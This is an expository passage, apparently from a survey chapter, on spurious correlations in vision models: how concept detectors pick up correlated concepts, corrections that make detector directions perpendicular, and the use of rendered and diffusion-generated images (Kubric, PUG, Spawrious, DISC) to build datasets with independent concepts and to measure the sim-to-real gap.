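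### How a detector comes to read the wrong concept

Researchers can also fit a detector to an already trained network. The detector is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. Its weights form a direction in activation space, called a *concept activation vector*. Researchers can find this direction by fitting a logistic regression to activations from images with and without the concept or, more simply, by subtracting the average activation of the images without the concept from the average of those with it.

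When two concepts are correlated, the second method's detector for one also responds to the other. Suppose a network represents a bird's beak along one direction u and its tail along a perpendicular direction w. Each has two equally common types, coded +1 and −1, and their correlation is ρ. The average tail value is ρ among birds with beak +1 and −ρ among birds with beak −1. Subtracting the two groups' average activations therefore gives a beak detector that points along u + ρw. At ρ = 0.5, the detector gives the tail half as much weight as the beak, even though the network represents them separately. At ρ = 0, it responds only to the beak.

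In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) made FunnyBirds images in which beak and tail types were correlated. Each of four beak types appeared with its preferred tail in 70% of its images and with each of the two other tails in 15%. If the four beaks are equally common, the first beak and its preferred tail have a correlation of about 0.53. The resulting detectors for correlated beaks and tails pointed in similar directions.

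The same happened with the natural correlations in CelebA, which is labelled with 40 attributes. Detectors for attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and a slightly open mouth, were closely aligned. Blond hair and neckties seldom occur together. Heatmaps of the regions that affected each detector showed that the blond-hair detector treated a necktie as evidence against blond hair.

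Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, looked for the problem in ordinary photographs. They fitted detectors for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, to the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. Their test had four steps:

1. Train a horse detector on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Apply it to other photographs without horses and collect 50 in which it wrongly reports one.
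3. Train a new detector that treats these 50 mistakes as its examples of horses.
4. Test both detectors on the same new photographs, half of them with horses.

Averaged over concepts, the normal detectors were right 81% of the time, and the detectors that had never seen the concept were right 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Detectors for sinks and toilets, which share a setting, reached only 0.44. Some of this overlap may be legitimate, since a cow mistaken for a horse shares the horse's legs and fur as well as its pasture setting.

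Replacing the backgrounds gives more direct evidence. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues put the test objects on random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary logistic detectors fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. The unnatural composites may explain part of this loss, but the accuracy of detectors trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. More training photographs improved the logistic detectors but not detectors based on averages, because a background that appears in 99 of 100 examples dominates the average.

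### Correcting detectors afterwards

Erogullari and colleagues tried to remove the overlap without collecting new images. They optimise all the detectors together and add a penalty for directions that are not perpendicular:

L = L_detect + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The first term measures how well the directions fit the concept labels. Each row of C is one detector's direction, so CCᵀ contains the similarities between all pairs and would equal I if every pair were perpendicular. The weight α sets the balance between the two aims.

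In both CelebA and FunnyBirds, the directions became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average the detectors separated images with a concept from images without it almost as well as before. Individual detectors changed more than the average. On CelebA, the detector for "pale skin" improved most and the one for "young" worsened most. A very large α made the directions perpendicular but nearly useless as detectors.

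The corrected directions also changed a network's behaviour more precisely. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie direction to the internal code of an image generator, the generator produced moustaches and glasses along with neckties. The corrected direction mostly added the necktie alone. In another test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the blond images in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. They then subtracted the timestamp direction from the activations of a classifier that had learned to rely on the timestamp. Subtracting the original direction helped only slightly on images with a timestamp and considerably reduced accuracy on clean ones. With the corrected direction, the classifier did well on both.

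These results show that a correction can work, but not that it generally recovers the right direction. In the beak-and-tail example, the perpendicular pair closest to the two mixed detectors is u and w, so the correction is perfect. This result depends on the network representing both parts equally strongly. If the tail's signal is three times as strong and ρ is still 0.5, the closest perpendicular pair (after scaling both detectors to length one) gives the beak detector a weight of 0.92 on u and 0.40 on w. Because the tail's signal is three times as large, the detector still responds more to the tail (1.19) than to the beak (0.92). Averages taken over images with independent beaks and tails give the correct direction however strongly the network represents each part.

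The penalty separates a concept only from others that have labels and detectors, so a horse detector would still rely on pasture unless someone also supplied a pasture detector. It also pushes concepts with related meanings, such as "moustache" and "no beard", toward perpendicular directions, which may be the wrong goal for them. Tests on CelebA cannot show whether the separation is useful, because a moustache does help to predict a necktie in that dataset.

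Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the misleading component from a car detector in a similar way, and visualisations then showed less road and vegetation. They note that this approach assumes that making directions perpendicular works better than training on more difficult examples, but they did not compare the two. Since they fitted each detector to only 100 images, a small set of independent images may often be the simpler choice. *Discover and Cure*, for example, uses generated images for its bank of concepts.

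### Separating faults of the data from faults of the model

Training on images with independent concepts will not help if the fault lies in the model. Skirzyński and colleagues found that existing datasets make it hard to tell whether it does. They reviewed the ten datasets used most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models, and every one had at least one problem, such as wrong labels, missing labels or concepts people disagree on. They therefore wrote generators that control these properties separately.

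One generator draws robots of two fictional types. Each robot has nine body parts, and each part has two basic forms, some with subtypes, which gives 7,680 different robots. The experimenter chooses how often each robot appears, which determines whether the parts are independent, and also chooses the rule that assigns the type. The generator can provide the same robots as images, as text or as a table of true concept values. If a model fails on images but succeeds on the table, the problem is in detecting the concepts. If it also fails on the table, detection cannot be the cause. The experimenter can then change only the labels or only the model.

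The other generator makes completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains every digit once, which gives 27 concepts. One wrong detection is enough for the model to reject a valid board. If each detector errs independently at a rate ε, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − ε)²⁷

or about 24% when every detector is 99% accurate. This weakness comes from combining many uncertain answers with a strict rule, and decorrelating the training images would not remove it. The concepts could not all be independent anyway. Swapping two different digits within a column leaves the column valid but breaks two rows at once.

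Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found faults in both the data and the design of models. The class-specific backgrounds were a fault in the data, since the same model did not have the problem when trained on the original images. The researchers also trained two bottleneck models on the same version of dSprites with independent concepts. One passed on probabilities between 0 and 1, and the other passed on unrestricted scores. The two were about equally accurate until the researchers replaced randomly chosen concept values with the correct ones. This raised the accuracy of the first model and sharply lowered that of the second, whose scores carried more information about other concepts. Corrections helped the second kind of model when it had a larger network for predicting the label. The concepts were already independent in the data, so whether they could be corrected safely depended on the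 model's design.

### From toy images to photographs

Six concepts fully determine each image in 3dshapes, and the dataset's 480,000 images cover every combination of their values. Once those concepts are independent, a model has no other property it could use to predict the label. A photograph also has lighting, texture, camera angle and many objects that no concept describes, and these may stay correlated with the label even when the chosen concepts are independent.

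Toy experiments also train and test on pictures from the same program, so they cannot measure the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss in performance when a model trained on rendered or generated images is tested on photographs. A detector might learn to recognise beaks perfectly in FunnyBirds and still fail on a photographed bird because the rendered beaks have clean edges and uniform colours. Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images.

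Photographs can also contain many more correlations than the images in these experiments. Träuble and colleagues correlated one pair at a time, and the chains in the modified dSprites and 3dshapes have at most five links. COCO has thousands of pairs of object kinds, and a single kitchen photograph can involve dozens of them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted detectors to photographs and showed that misleading correlations matter in such scenes, but they did not train a detector on independent images for comparison. That comparison would need images that can be controlled as fully as those from a toy program but are realistic enough for the result to apply to photographs.

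## Rendering scenes from 3D models

Film studios and game developers use software called a *renderer*, which offers the same control as the toy programs but makes far more realistic pictures. It calculates how light travels through a virtual scene to a virtual camera. Every object, surface and lamp is a file or a number that a script can set, so a designer can produce a picture for each row of a concept table.

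*Kubric* (Greff, Belletti et al., 2022) presents a free library that connects Blender, an open-source renderer, to a physics simulator. *PUG* (Bordes, Shekhar et al., 2023) uses the Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, to make four sets of images for training and testing vision models.

### From a row of the table to a labelled image

A typical script makes one image in eight steps:

1. Choose the 3D models, known as *assets*. Most are meshes of small polygons that describe an object's surface.
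2. Give each surface a material, which sets its colour, its texture and how it reflects or transmits light.
3. Light the scene with lamps, with a panoramic photograph that surrounds the scene and shines on it from all sides, or with both.
4. Position and aim the camera.
5. Place the objects, and try new positions for any that overlap.
6. Run a physics simulation, if the scene needs one, so that objects fall, collide and come to rest.
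7. Render the picture.
8. Export the labels. The software knows which object produced each pixel, so it can write out exact outlines, distances and bounding boxes without a human annotator.

An example script for Kubric puts eight objects on a floor. For each object, it randomly picks a shape from a small library, a colour, a starting velocity, whether the material is metallic, and whether it lets light through. No choice depends on another, so these properties are independent by construction. Running the script again with a different random seed gives a new scene.

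PUG: Animals, one of the four sets, contains every combination of its concepts instead of a random sample. Its 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four skin textures and four camera angles make 70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images. Each animal appears against each background 48 times, and combinations of three or more concepts are balanced too. If a model recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum, Bordes and colleagues can attribute the failure to the background because the elephant is the same in both images.

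### Limits on what a designer can render

The first constraint is the number and quality of available 3D models, or assets. PUG: Animals has only one model for each animal, so anything peculiar to that model, such as the curve of the elephant's trunk, is perfectly correlated with the label. Randomising the background does not remove this correlation. PUG: ImageNet, a test set from the same project, has 724 assets for 151 classes, or about five per class. ShapeNet is much larger, with 51,300 models in 55 categories, but Greff and colleagues had to close holes in the models' surfaces, fix rendering faults and build simplified shapes for detecting collisions.

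Too few backgrounds cause a similar problem. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on all the animals against 50 of the 64 backgrounds, with animal and background independent. The network classified more than 99% of these images correctly, but its accuracy on the other 14 backgrounds was 80%. When it was trained on only 30 backgrounds, its accuracy on the remaining 34 was much lower. Independence therefore protects a model from relying on particular backgrounds, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can handle new ones.

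In another version of this experiment, a few animals appeared against all 64 backgrounds during training, while the rest appeared only against the original selection. The additional images lowered accuracy, probably because the extra backgrounds appeared only with those few animals and so became evidence for them. This explanation is incomplete, because the same change with skin textures raised accuracy once ten animals had every texture.

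Plausible scenes also take work to build. A kitchen needs surfaces at the right height, cupboards against the walls and objects resting on something. Bordes and colleagues avoided most of this work by using ready-made assets and putting one or two animals in each setting. Such scenes are enough to separate an animal from its background, but they contain few of the overlapping correlations found in COCO.

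People and animals are harder to render than furniture because they bend and move. Cascante-Bonilla, Shehada and colleagues, in *Going Beyond Nouns With Vision & Language Models Using Synthetic Data* (2023), found that common asset collections usually lack human models that can be animated. For their dataset, SyViC, they animated adjustable body models with recorded human motion. The figures passed through furniture until the researchers gave each body part a collision surface. The body models come without clothing, so the researchers wrapped images of clothes around them. When Kubric was released, it could not simulate cloth, fog or fire.

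Small errors in materials and lighting can affect every image. The simulator behind SyViC simplifies lighting, reflections and camera sensor noise, and Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues warn that this may weaken a model's ability to recognise colours under different lights. Making materials by hand takes time and expertise. Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) observe in *SynthRender and I-AsSET* that handmade materials for factory parts still leave out the small imperfections of real objects.

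Rendering time limits how many combinations of factors a dataset can cover. Kubric traces the paths of light rays, which captures soft shadows and reflections but can take up to 100 times as long as the method used in most games. The PUG images took about one second each on one graphics processor, and 64 processors rendered the whole animal set in about an hour. Rendering every combination is often impractical, though. Combining all the assets, backgrounds, sizes, textures, orientations and lights in PUG: ImageNet would produce about 6.6 billion images, which would take one processor 210 years at that speed.

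In PUG: ImageNet, Bordes and colleagues changed one property at a time, so they needed only 88,328 images. This design suits a test set because it shows which change causes a failure. In a training set, it would make the properties correlated, because unusual lighting would never appear with an unusual texture. Drawing each property independently at random would avoid this correlation with the same number of images.

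### How independent draws can produce dependent images

Even when a script draws every property independently, the properties may be correlated in the finished images. One cause is the rule that objects must not overlap. Suppose a script puts two objects on a shelf one metre long, and each is equally likely to be 10 or 40 centimetres wide. If the script discards overlapping arrangements and starts again with two new objects, the share of images with two wide objects falls from 25% to 6%, because wide objects overlap more often. The two widths then have a correlation of about −0.18. Since some kinds of object, such as fridges and sofas, are wider than others, such as cups, the presence of one kind would become correlated with the presence of another.

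Kubric's example script keeps the object and redraws only its position. This leaves the widths independent as long as there is a free space. On the shelf, though, the first wide object lands too near the middle a third of the time and leaves no room for a second one. The script would then have to drop the second object or start again, and either would make the widths correlated again. Moving both objects would solve this. Two wide objects would still always lie at opposite ends of the shelf, but this matters only if position is one of the concepts.

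Objects also hide each other. Suppose two objects are each present in half the images, independently, and whenever both are present there is a 20% chance that one completely hides the other. Their labels are uncorrelated, but their visibility has a correlation of −0.10. The problem grows with the number of objects. If every other object had a 5% chance of hiding a given target, the target would be visible in 60% of scenes with ten other objects and in 13% of scenes with 40. Fair-coin sampling from 20 or 80 kinds of object, respectively, produces scenes about this crowded.

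A script can easily detect hidden objects by using the exported outlines to count how many pixels of each object are visible. Bordes and colleagues did not filter their images this way and say that some may contain hidden objects. Deleting the affected images would only partly fix the problem, because it removes scenes that contain both objects, which would leave a correlation of about −0.06 in the two-object example. It is better to keep the row of the table and render it again with a new layout or camera angle until everything on the list is visible.

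Lighting can also link concepts. A panoramic photograph often provides both the background and the lighting, so an object in front of a sunset also looks orange. Araya-Martinez and colleagues weaken this link by adding three lamps with their own random settings. Physics links an object's shape to its position, since a dropped ball rolls away while a dropped box stays where it is.

Other correlations come from choices in the script. PUG: SPAR, another of the PUG sets, includes pictures of two animals with different textures, such as one blue and one red. The blue animal is always on the left, so colour and position are perfectly correlated in these pictures. Bordes and colleagues use the set only for testing, but a model trained on it could learn to answer "blue" for whichever animal is on the left. A designer should measure correlations in the finished images as well as in the table.

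### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

The usual way to measure the sim-to-real gap is to train a model on renders and compare its accuracy on new renders with its accuracy on photographs. In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) did this for ten kinds of object. They took 3D models from ShapeNet, randomised the material, lighting, and camera distance and angle, and put each rendered object on a randomly chosen background image. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. *Strong augmentation* in the table means they also randomly cropped, resized and recoloured the training images.

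| Training images | Accuracy on new renders | On new renders without a background | On photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 120,000 | 87.6% | 78.6% | 23.4% |
| New images at every step | 98.2% | 96.4% | 25.0% |
| Fixed set, strong augmentation | 94.9% | 95.3% | 42.2% |
| New images at every step, strong augmentation | 96.3% | 96.5% | 42.8% |

The last row shows a gap of 53 percentage points. Removing the background did not change that network's accuracy on new renders, so it had learned to recognise objects without their context, as the random backgrounds were meant to ensure. It still misclassified more than half of the photographs, because they differed from the renders in other ways.

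Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled the training set with renders of the same kind, up to 12.8 million images. Accuracy on renders became nearly perfect, but accuracy on photographs almost stopped rising.

These numbers are mainly of historical interest, because developers rarely train a classifier from scratch on renders alone. The same study got better results when it used renders for pretraining. Tang and Jia pretrained a network on their 12.8 million renders, trained it further on an older set of renders, and tested it on photographs. It got 55.0% right, while a network pretrained on ImageNet got 57.1%. The rendered set was ten times the size of ImageNet, so this doesn't show that a render is as useful as a photograph. Greff and colleagues ran a similar pilot with ShapeNet objects on random backgrounds and then adapted the network to standard collections of photographs. Pretraining on the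 renders closed about half of the gap between pretraining that taught the network nothing about objects and pretraining on ImageNet.

Photographs of crowded scenes were still hard to classify. In two further tests, Tang and Jia trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on renders of single objects. It correctly classified 51.9% of photographs of 49 classes from several sources, but only 22.0% of photographs of 39 classes from MetaShift, where objects appear in complex and varied contexts. The two tests also use different classes, so context may not explain the whole drop.

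Accuracy also drops in the opposite direction, from photographs to renders. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs scored 81.5% on photographs and 29.5% on the PUG: ImageNet renders with different backgrounds. Some of these backgrounds, such as a space hangar, would be difficult for a model trained on photographs, no matter how realistic they looked.

Renders work much better when the 3D models match the exact objects in the photographs. Araya-Martinez and colleagues trained detectors on sets of 4,000 renders to find 32 kinds of industrial object, then tested them on 508 real photographs containing 19,672 labelled objects. The best result was a mean average precision of 95.1%. This score combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box and the true box share at least half of the area the two cover together.

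This score isn't directly comparable with classification accuracy, but the difference between the tasks probably matters more than the difference between the measures. One good 3D model can represent every copy of a factory part because the copies have nearly the same shape, but no single model can represent all waterbirds.

### Variety or realism

Designers have two main ways to reduce the gap between rendered images and real photographs. With *photorealism*, they try to make each image look like a photograph. With *domain randomisation*, they give up some realism for variety, varying materials, lights, positions and backgrounds widely and including combinations that look wrong. They hope a network will then treat a real photograph as one more variation.

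Domain randomisation varies each concept widely. It usually also makes concepts independent, because a script draws each property separately. But independence only concerns how concepts combine, so concepts can be independent without varying widely. In PUG: Animals, for example, the 70 animals are perfectly independent of their backgrounds, but their shapes do not vary at all.

Tang and Jia measured the effect of variety by holding one property fixed in the training images and testing on renders in which everything varied.

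| Property held fixed or narrowed in training | Accuracy on fully varied renders |
|---|---|
| None | 87.6% |
| Position of the lamp | 86.5–87.1% |
| Distance of the camera | 68.8–80.8% |
| Material of the object | 50.3–79.6% |
| Angle of the camera | 24.6–33.8% |
| Background (left blank) | 17.7% |

The table shows how much worse a model does when its training images leave out variation that the test images contain. It doesn't show which variation helps with photographs, because all the test images came from the same renderer. Varying the light made little difference in these tests, but one lamp lit the test images from a limited range of positions, and lighting varies much more in photographs.

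Araya-Martinez and colleagues made this comparison with photographs, using three sets of industrial objects. Four choices consistently helped: placing objects by physics simulation, randomising their materials, using coloured lights, and drawing light settings from an exponential distribution. They conclude that how a designer constructs the variation can matter more than the number of images.

The preferred method is *guided domain randomisation*, which draws lighting, materials and positions from physically plausible ranges instead of arbitrary ones. Mixing random and realistic choices might work because both kinds helped. Coloured lights and random materials add variety, while physics makes the positions more realistic. The experiments cover manufactured parts, however, so the same settings may not be best for animals or street scenes.

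Realism matters surprisingly little for some tasks, such as estimating *optical flow*, the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. Greff and colleagues trained the same network on three synthetic datasets and tested it on real footage of street driving. The average error was 7.6 pixels after training on flat pictures of moving chairs, 4.8 after training on Kubric's realistic 3D scenes, and 4.7 after training on AutoFlow's flat, randomly shaped polygons. AutoFlow had an advantage over the Kubric scenes because its makers had used an algorithm to tune the variation. Following a moving edge also requires less knowledge of what objects look like than telling a waterbird from a landbird.

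### Effects on vision-language models

A *vision-language model* connects pictures with text. The best-known example, CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image. It recognises objects well but is often insensitive to how they are arranged, so it may give "a cup on a book" and "a book on a cup" nearly the same score for the same image. Few pairs of photographs differ only in the arrangement of their objects, but a renderer can make as many such pairs as a designer wants.

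Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues made 767,738 images for SyViC from random objects, materials, people, actions and camera positions. A program turned the scene data for each image into a caption. They trained CLIP further on these pairs and tested it on photographs. On VL-Checklist, where a model must choose between a true caption and one with a changed word, the score rose from 65.5% to 69.9%. On ARO, a test of attributes, relations and word order, it rose from 57.2% to 67.1%. Average accuracy on 21 ordinary recognition tasks fell slightly, from 56.1% to 55.3%. Simpler training on the same images reduced it to 53.8%, so the loss depended on the training method as well as the images.

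The researchers also changed the contents of the dataset and repeated the VL-Checklist test.

| Training images | Average score | Score for relations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| People, physics, random sizes and materials | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| The same, with random colours as well | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| The same as the second row, without physics | 67.5% | 65.9% |

Physics accounts for more than half of the improvement in relations, perhaps because objects and people floating in the air are poor examples of "on" or "next to". Random colours made the results worse. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues suspect that unnatural colours taught CLIP false associations between objects and colours and damaged the true ones it had learned from photographs. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument that some correlations are worth keeping. However, the test photographs contain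 the usual associations, which favours a model that relies on them, so the experiment doesn't show how either version of CLIP would do on objects with unusual colours, such as a purple banana.

There is also reason to doubt the gain on ARO, because some of the benchmark's false captions are absurd, such as "the grass eating the horse", and a model can reject them without using the picture. Bordes and colleagues trained CLIP on about 250,000 renders of their own and raised its ARO score by a similar amount, eight percentage points. They then tested it on PUG: SPAR, where both captions are equally plausible. Its accuracy at telling left from right went from 49.8% to 50.8% with one animal and from 54.4% to 54.2% with two, where guessing would give 50%. They could not run this test on the model trained with SyViC, so they don't know whether its gains are more genuine.

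### Combining a renderer with a generative model

A renderer gives good control over a scene but often gets its appearance wrong. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic image emerges, but it follows instructions less reliably. Repasky, Dick and Abbasnejad, in *BLURD* (2024), combine the two to make pictures of faces:

1. Render a 3D model of a person with the chosen hair colour, clothes, age, background and camera angle.
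2. Export a map of the distance to each visible point and another of the direction that each surface faces.
3. Add a coarse map of the colours in the render and a text prompt that describes the chosen properties.
4. Give all of these, together with the render itself, to a version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, which produces the final picture.

Repasky and colleagues asked people to rate how realistic such pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain renders averaged 2.42, the combined pictures 3.98 and real celebrity photographs 4.70. Pictures made from the text prompt alone scored slightly higher than the combined ones, at 4.19, but lost much of the control over individual properties. Colours spread from the hair to the shirt or the background, which mixed properties that had been chosen independently.

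The added realism also improved results on photographs. Repasky and colleagues trained two networks to outline hair, skin, eyes and other parts of a face, one on plain renders and the other on the combined pictures. They tested both on celebrity photographs with outlines drawn by hand. The network trained on the combined pictures did better with every kind of augmentation they tried.

The method still depends on the quality of the 3D models. Crude models leave visible faults in the final pictures because the diffusion model follows their shapes too closely. Loosening the guidance removes the faults but lets the diffusion model change the chosen properties more. It may then fill in details according to correlations in its training data. Araya-Martinez and colleagues also point out that a generative model can move an object's edges, so labels exported from the renderer may no longer match the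 picture.

Their 2026 work uses generative models to make the assets instead of the final image. They compare several methods. TRELLIS, a generative model, produces a complete textured 3D object from one or a few photographs. MeshyAI creates materials from a single photograph for a shape the designer already has. *3D Gaussian splatting* reconstructs an object from photographs taken from many sides, but the result needs cleaning up by hand.

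The renderer still makes the final image from an explicit scene, so the labels are exact and the designer controls position, light and camera. The realism of the object now depends on the reconstruction. If the only photograph shows the front, the software has to generate the back, and every render of that asset will use the same made-up back. A designer would need several such assets for each class to keep these details from correlating with the label.

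## Generating images from text prompts

A text-to-image model can generate images for a row of the concept table without any 3D assets. The designer writes the row as a sentence, such as "a waterbird on a forest path under a cloudy sky", and the model produces as many pictures as needed. Each picture can show a different bird, pose and forest, so no single 3D shape has to represent a whole class. But a picture may not match its sentence, and unlike a renderer, the model can't export exact labels.

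### How a diffusion model follows a prompt

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, summarise how Stable Diffusion works. One network compresses each training image into a smaller array of numbers, the *latent*. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers and its latent has 16,384. Another network then learns to remove noise from latents:

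1. Take the latent z₀ of a training image, along with its caption c.
2. Choose a random time step t and mix the latent with random noise ε, so that z_t = √ᾱ_t z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so late time steps are almost pure noise.
3. Give the network the mixture, the time step and a numerical encoding of the caption, and let it predict the noise.
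4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε‖².

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step, usually over a few dozen steps. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. Training also includes examples without a caption, and generation combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + ω[ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

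Here ∅ is an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes, and a value of ω above 1 amplifies it. This technique, *classifier-free guidance*, makes pictures match their prompts more closely.

The training objective is an average over captioned images, so, as with ERM, errors on rare combinations add little to the loss. A generator therefore has the same weakness as the classifiers its images are supposed to improve.

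### A factorial dataset of dogs

The usual way to make a balanced set is to write a prompt for every combination of concepts, generate the same number of images for each, and check them automatically. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, made 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of location in this way:

1. Fill in a prompt template with a breed, a location and random values for the fur, pose and time of day. Each pairing of breed and location has 72 versions.
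2. Generate a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.4.
3. Run a captioning model, which writes a short description of the picture.
4. Keep the picture only if the description contains required keywords, such as "dog". This step removes pictures in which the generator left out the animal.
5. Collect 3,168 accepted pictures for each combination that a training or test set needs.

Equal numbers from all 24 combinations of breed and location would make the two independent. Lynch and colleagues used their control for the opposite purpose, to build correlated training sets and test sets in which the correlations change. The hardest version of each type looks like this:

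| Breed | One-to-one: main training location | One-to-one: test location | Many-to-many: training locations | Many-to-many: test locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Beach, snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Mountain, desert | Beach, snow |

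In the one-to-one version, each breed appears in its main location in 97% of the images in one part of the training set and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed show a beach. A classifier that used only the location would be right about 94% of the time in training and never in the test.

In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two locations in training. Snow rules out labradors and corgis but doesn't distinguish bulldogs from dachshunds, so a classifier also has to use the dog's features. It can still use the location to choose between the two pairs, but in the test the location always indicates the wrong pair.

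Lynch and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with six methods. The table shows the test accuracy of three of them. CORAL penalises differences in the average and spread of the network's internal features between the two parts of the training set. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
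| ERM | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| GroupDRO | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 89.7% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

All six methods scored 98–99% on new pictures that kept the training correlations. The ERM models' errors were also consistent with using the shortcut. In the hard one-to-one version, for instance, their most common error was labeling a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stood in snow, where only labradors had appeared in the training set.

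These results don't establish that many-to-many correlations are harder in general. Lynch and colleagues chose the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did on them and offer no theory of why some arrangements are harder. The generator may also have caused some of the errors. A caption that mentions a dog doesn't confirm the breed, so if Stable Diffusion drew some dachshunds in snow with a labrador's build, the resulting errors would be wrongly attributed to the classifier.

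The benchmark measures how much correlation harms a classifier, but not how much independent images help, because Lynch and colleagues did not train a classifier on all 24 combinations in equal numbers. Their test images are also generated, so the results don't measure the sim-to-real gap.

### A bank of single concepts

Another approach asks the generator only for one concept at a time. DISC, the method that *Discover and Cure* introduces, uses a bank of 224 concepts, including colours, textures, landscapes, furniture and body parts. Stable Diffusion made 200 pictures of each from a prompt that contained only the concept's name. DISC blends these pictures into photographs as follows:

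1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way. Use its features and predictions to sort the photographs of each class into two or three clusters, and join one cluster from each class to form an environment.
2. Fit a concept activation vector for every concept, using pictures from the bank.
3. For each environment, calculate how strongly a training step on its photographs would push the classifier's final layer along each concept's direction. A concept is suspect if this push varies widely between environments. DISC links it to the class that it favours most.
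4. Take photographs of the other classes and blend in pictures of the suspect concept: x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x_concept. The label stays the same.
5. Train on the blends, then repeat from step 2 with the updated classifier.

The weight λ is random and averages one half, so a blended image looks like a double exposure. If cats in the training images often lie on beds, DISC blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs so that beds no longer predict the label "cat".

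On the version of MetaShift with cats and dogs, DISC raised worst-group accuracy from 62.1% with ERM to 73.5%. GroupDRO, the next best method, reached 66.0%. On Waterbirds, DISC scored 88.7%, below GroupDRO's 90.6%, and needed extra weight on the minority groups to reach that score. Picking concepts at random lowered DISC's worst-group accuracy to 64.5% on MetaShift and 85.9% on Waterbirds.

A harder test used photographs of skin lesions with seven overlapping spurious concepts, including hair, rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. The training sets strengthened the correlations between these concepts and melanoma, and the test sets reversed them. Each classifier's score was the chance that it ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion, so guessing would score 50%. DISC scored 55.1%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier method and 36.4% for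 ERM.

The concept bank contained no rulers, but DISC picked out "stripes", which look like the marks on a ruler. Deleting "sofa" and "bed" from the bank lowered performance on MetaShift by only 0.2 percentage points, and deleting "bamboo" and "forest" lowered it on Waterbirds by 0.9 points. Related concepts can evidently substitute for missing ones, so the bank doesn't have to be perfect.

*Discover and Cure* also compares generated pictures with photographs of the same concept. In BRODEN, a collection of photographs labelled with visual concepts, trees often appear with people, for example on hikes. The generated pictures of trees included people much less often. This comparison was made by eye, without counts, but the difference suggests that a short prompt can remove some of the correlations found in photographs. The paper also warns that generators may have biases of their own.

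### When the usual combination wins

Other correlations appear between a subject and its setting when the prompt specifies only the subject. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "a duck" almost always produces a picture with water, and "a polar bear" one with snow. A factorial dataset depends mainly on what the model generates when the prompt specifies a different setting.

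Huberman and colleagues say a *contextual contradiction* occurs when a prompt combines concepts A and B, but the generator has learned to associate A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B. For example, the generator associates butterflies with flowers, so a prompt for a butterfly in a beehive often produces a butterfly on a flower. They traced such failures to the network's *attention maps*, which show how strongly each word influences each region of the picture. In a prompt about a woman writing with a dart, "writing" and "dart" both influenced the region of the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, so the generator drew her with a pen.

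GPT-4o, a language model that can also process images, rated how well pictures matched their prompts on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX.1, an image generator released in 2024, averaged 93.5 on simple prompts, 78.9 on 500 prompts that defy common sense, and 57.2 on 40 prompts with contextual contradictions. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 82.6 on the prompts that defy common sense and 57.5 on those with contextual contradictions.

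Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, had found the same pattern in older generators. Their standard example is iced cola in a teacup, which the generators drew as cola in a glass. They collected 499 difficult pairs of concepts with the help of a language model, wrote five prompts for each pair and generated four pictures per prompt. For 272 pairs, human reviewers found no correct picture among the 20. The researchers had searched for pairs that fail, so this result doesn't mean that half of all unusual pairs are impossible to draw.

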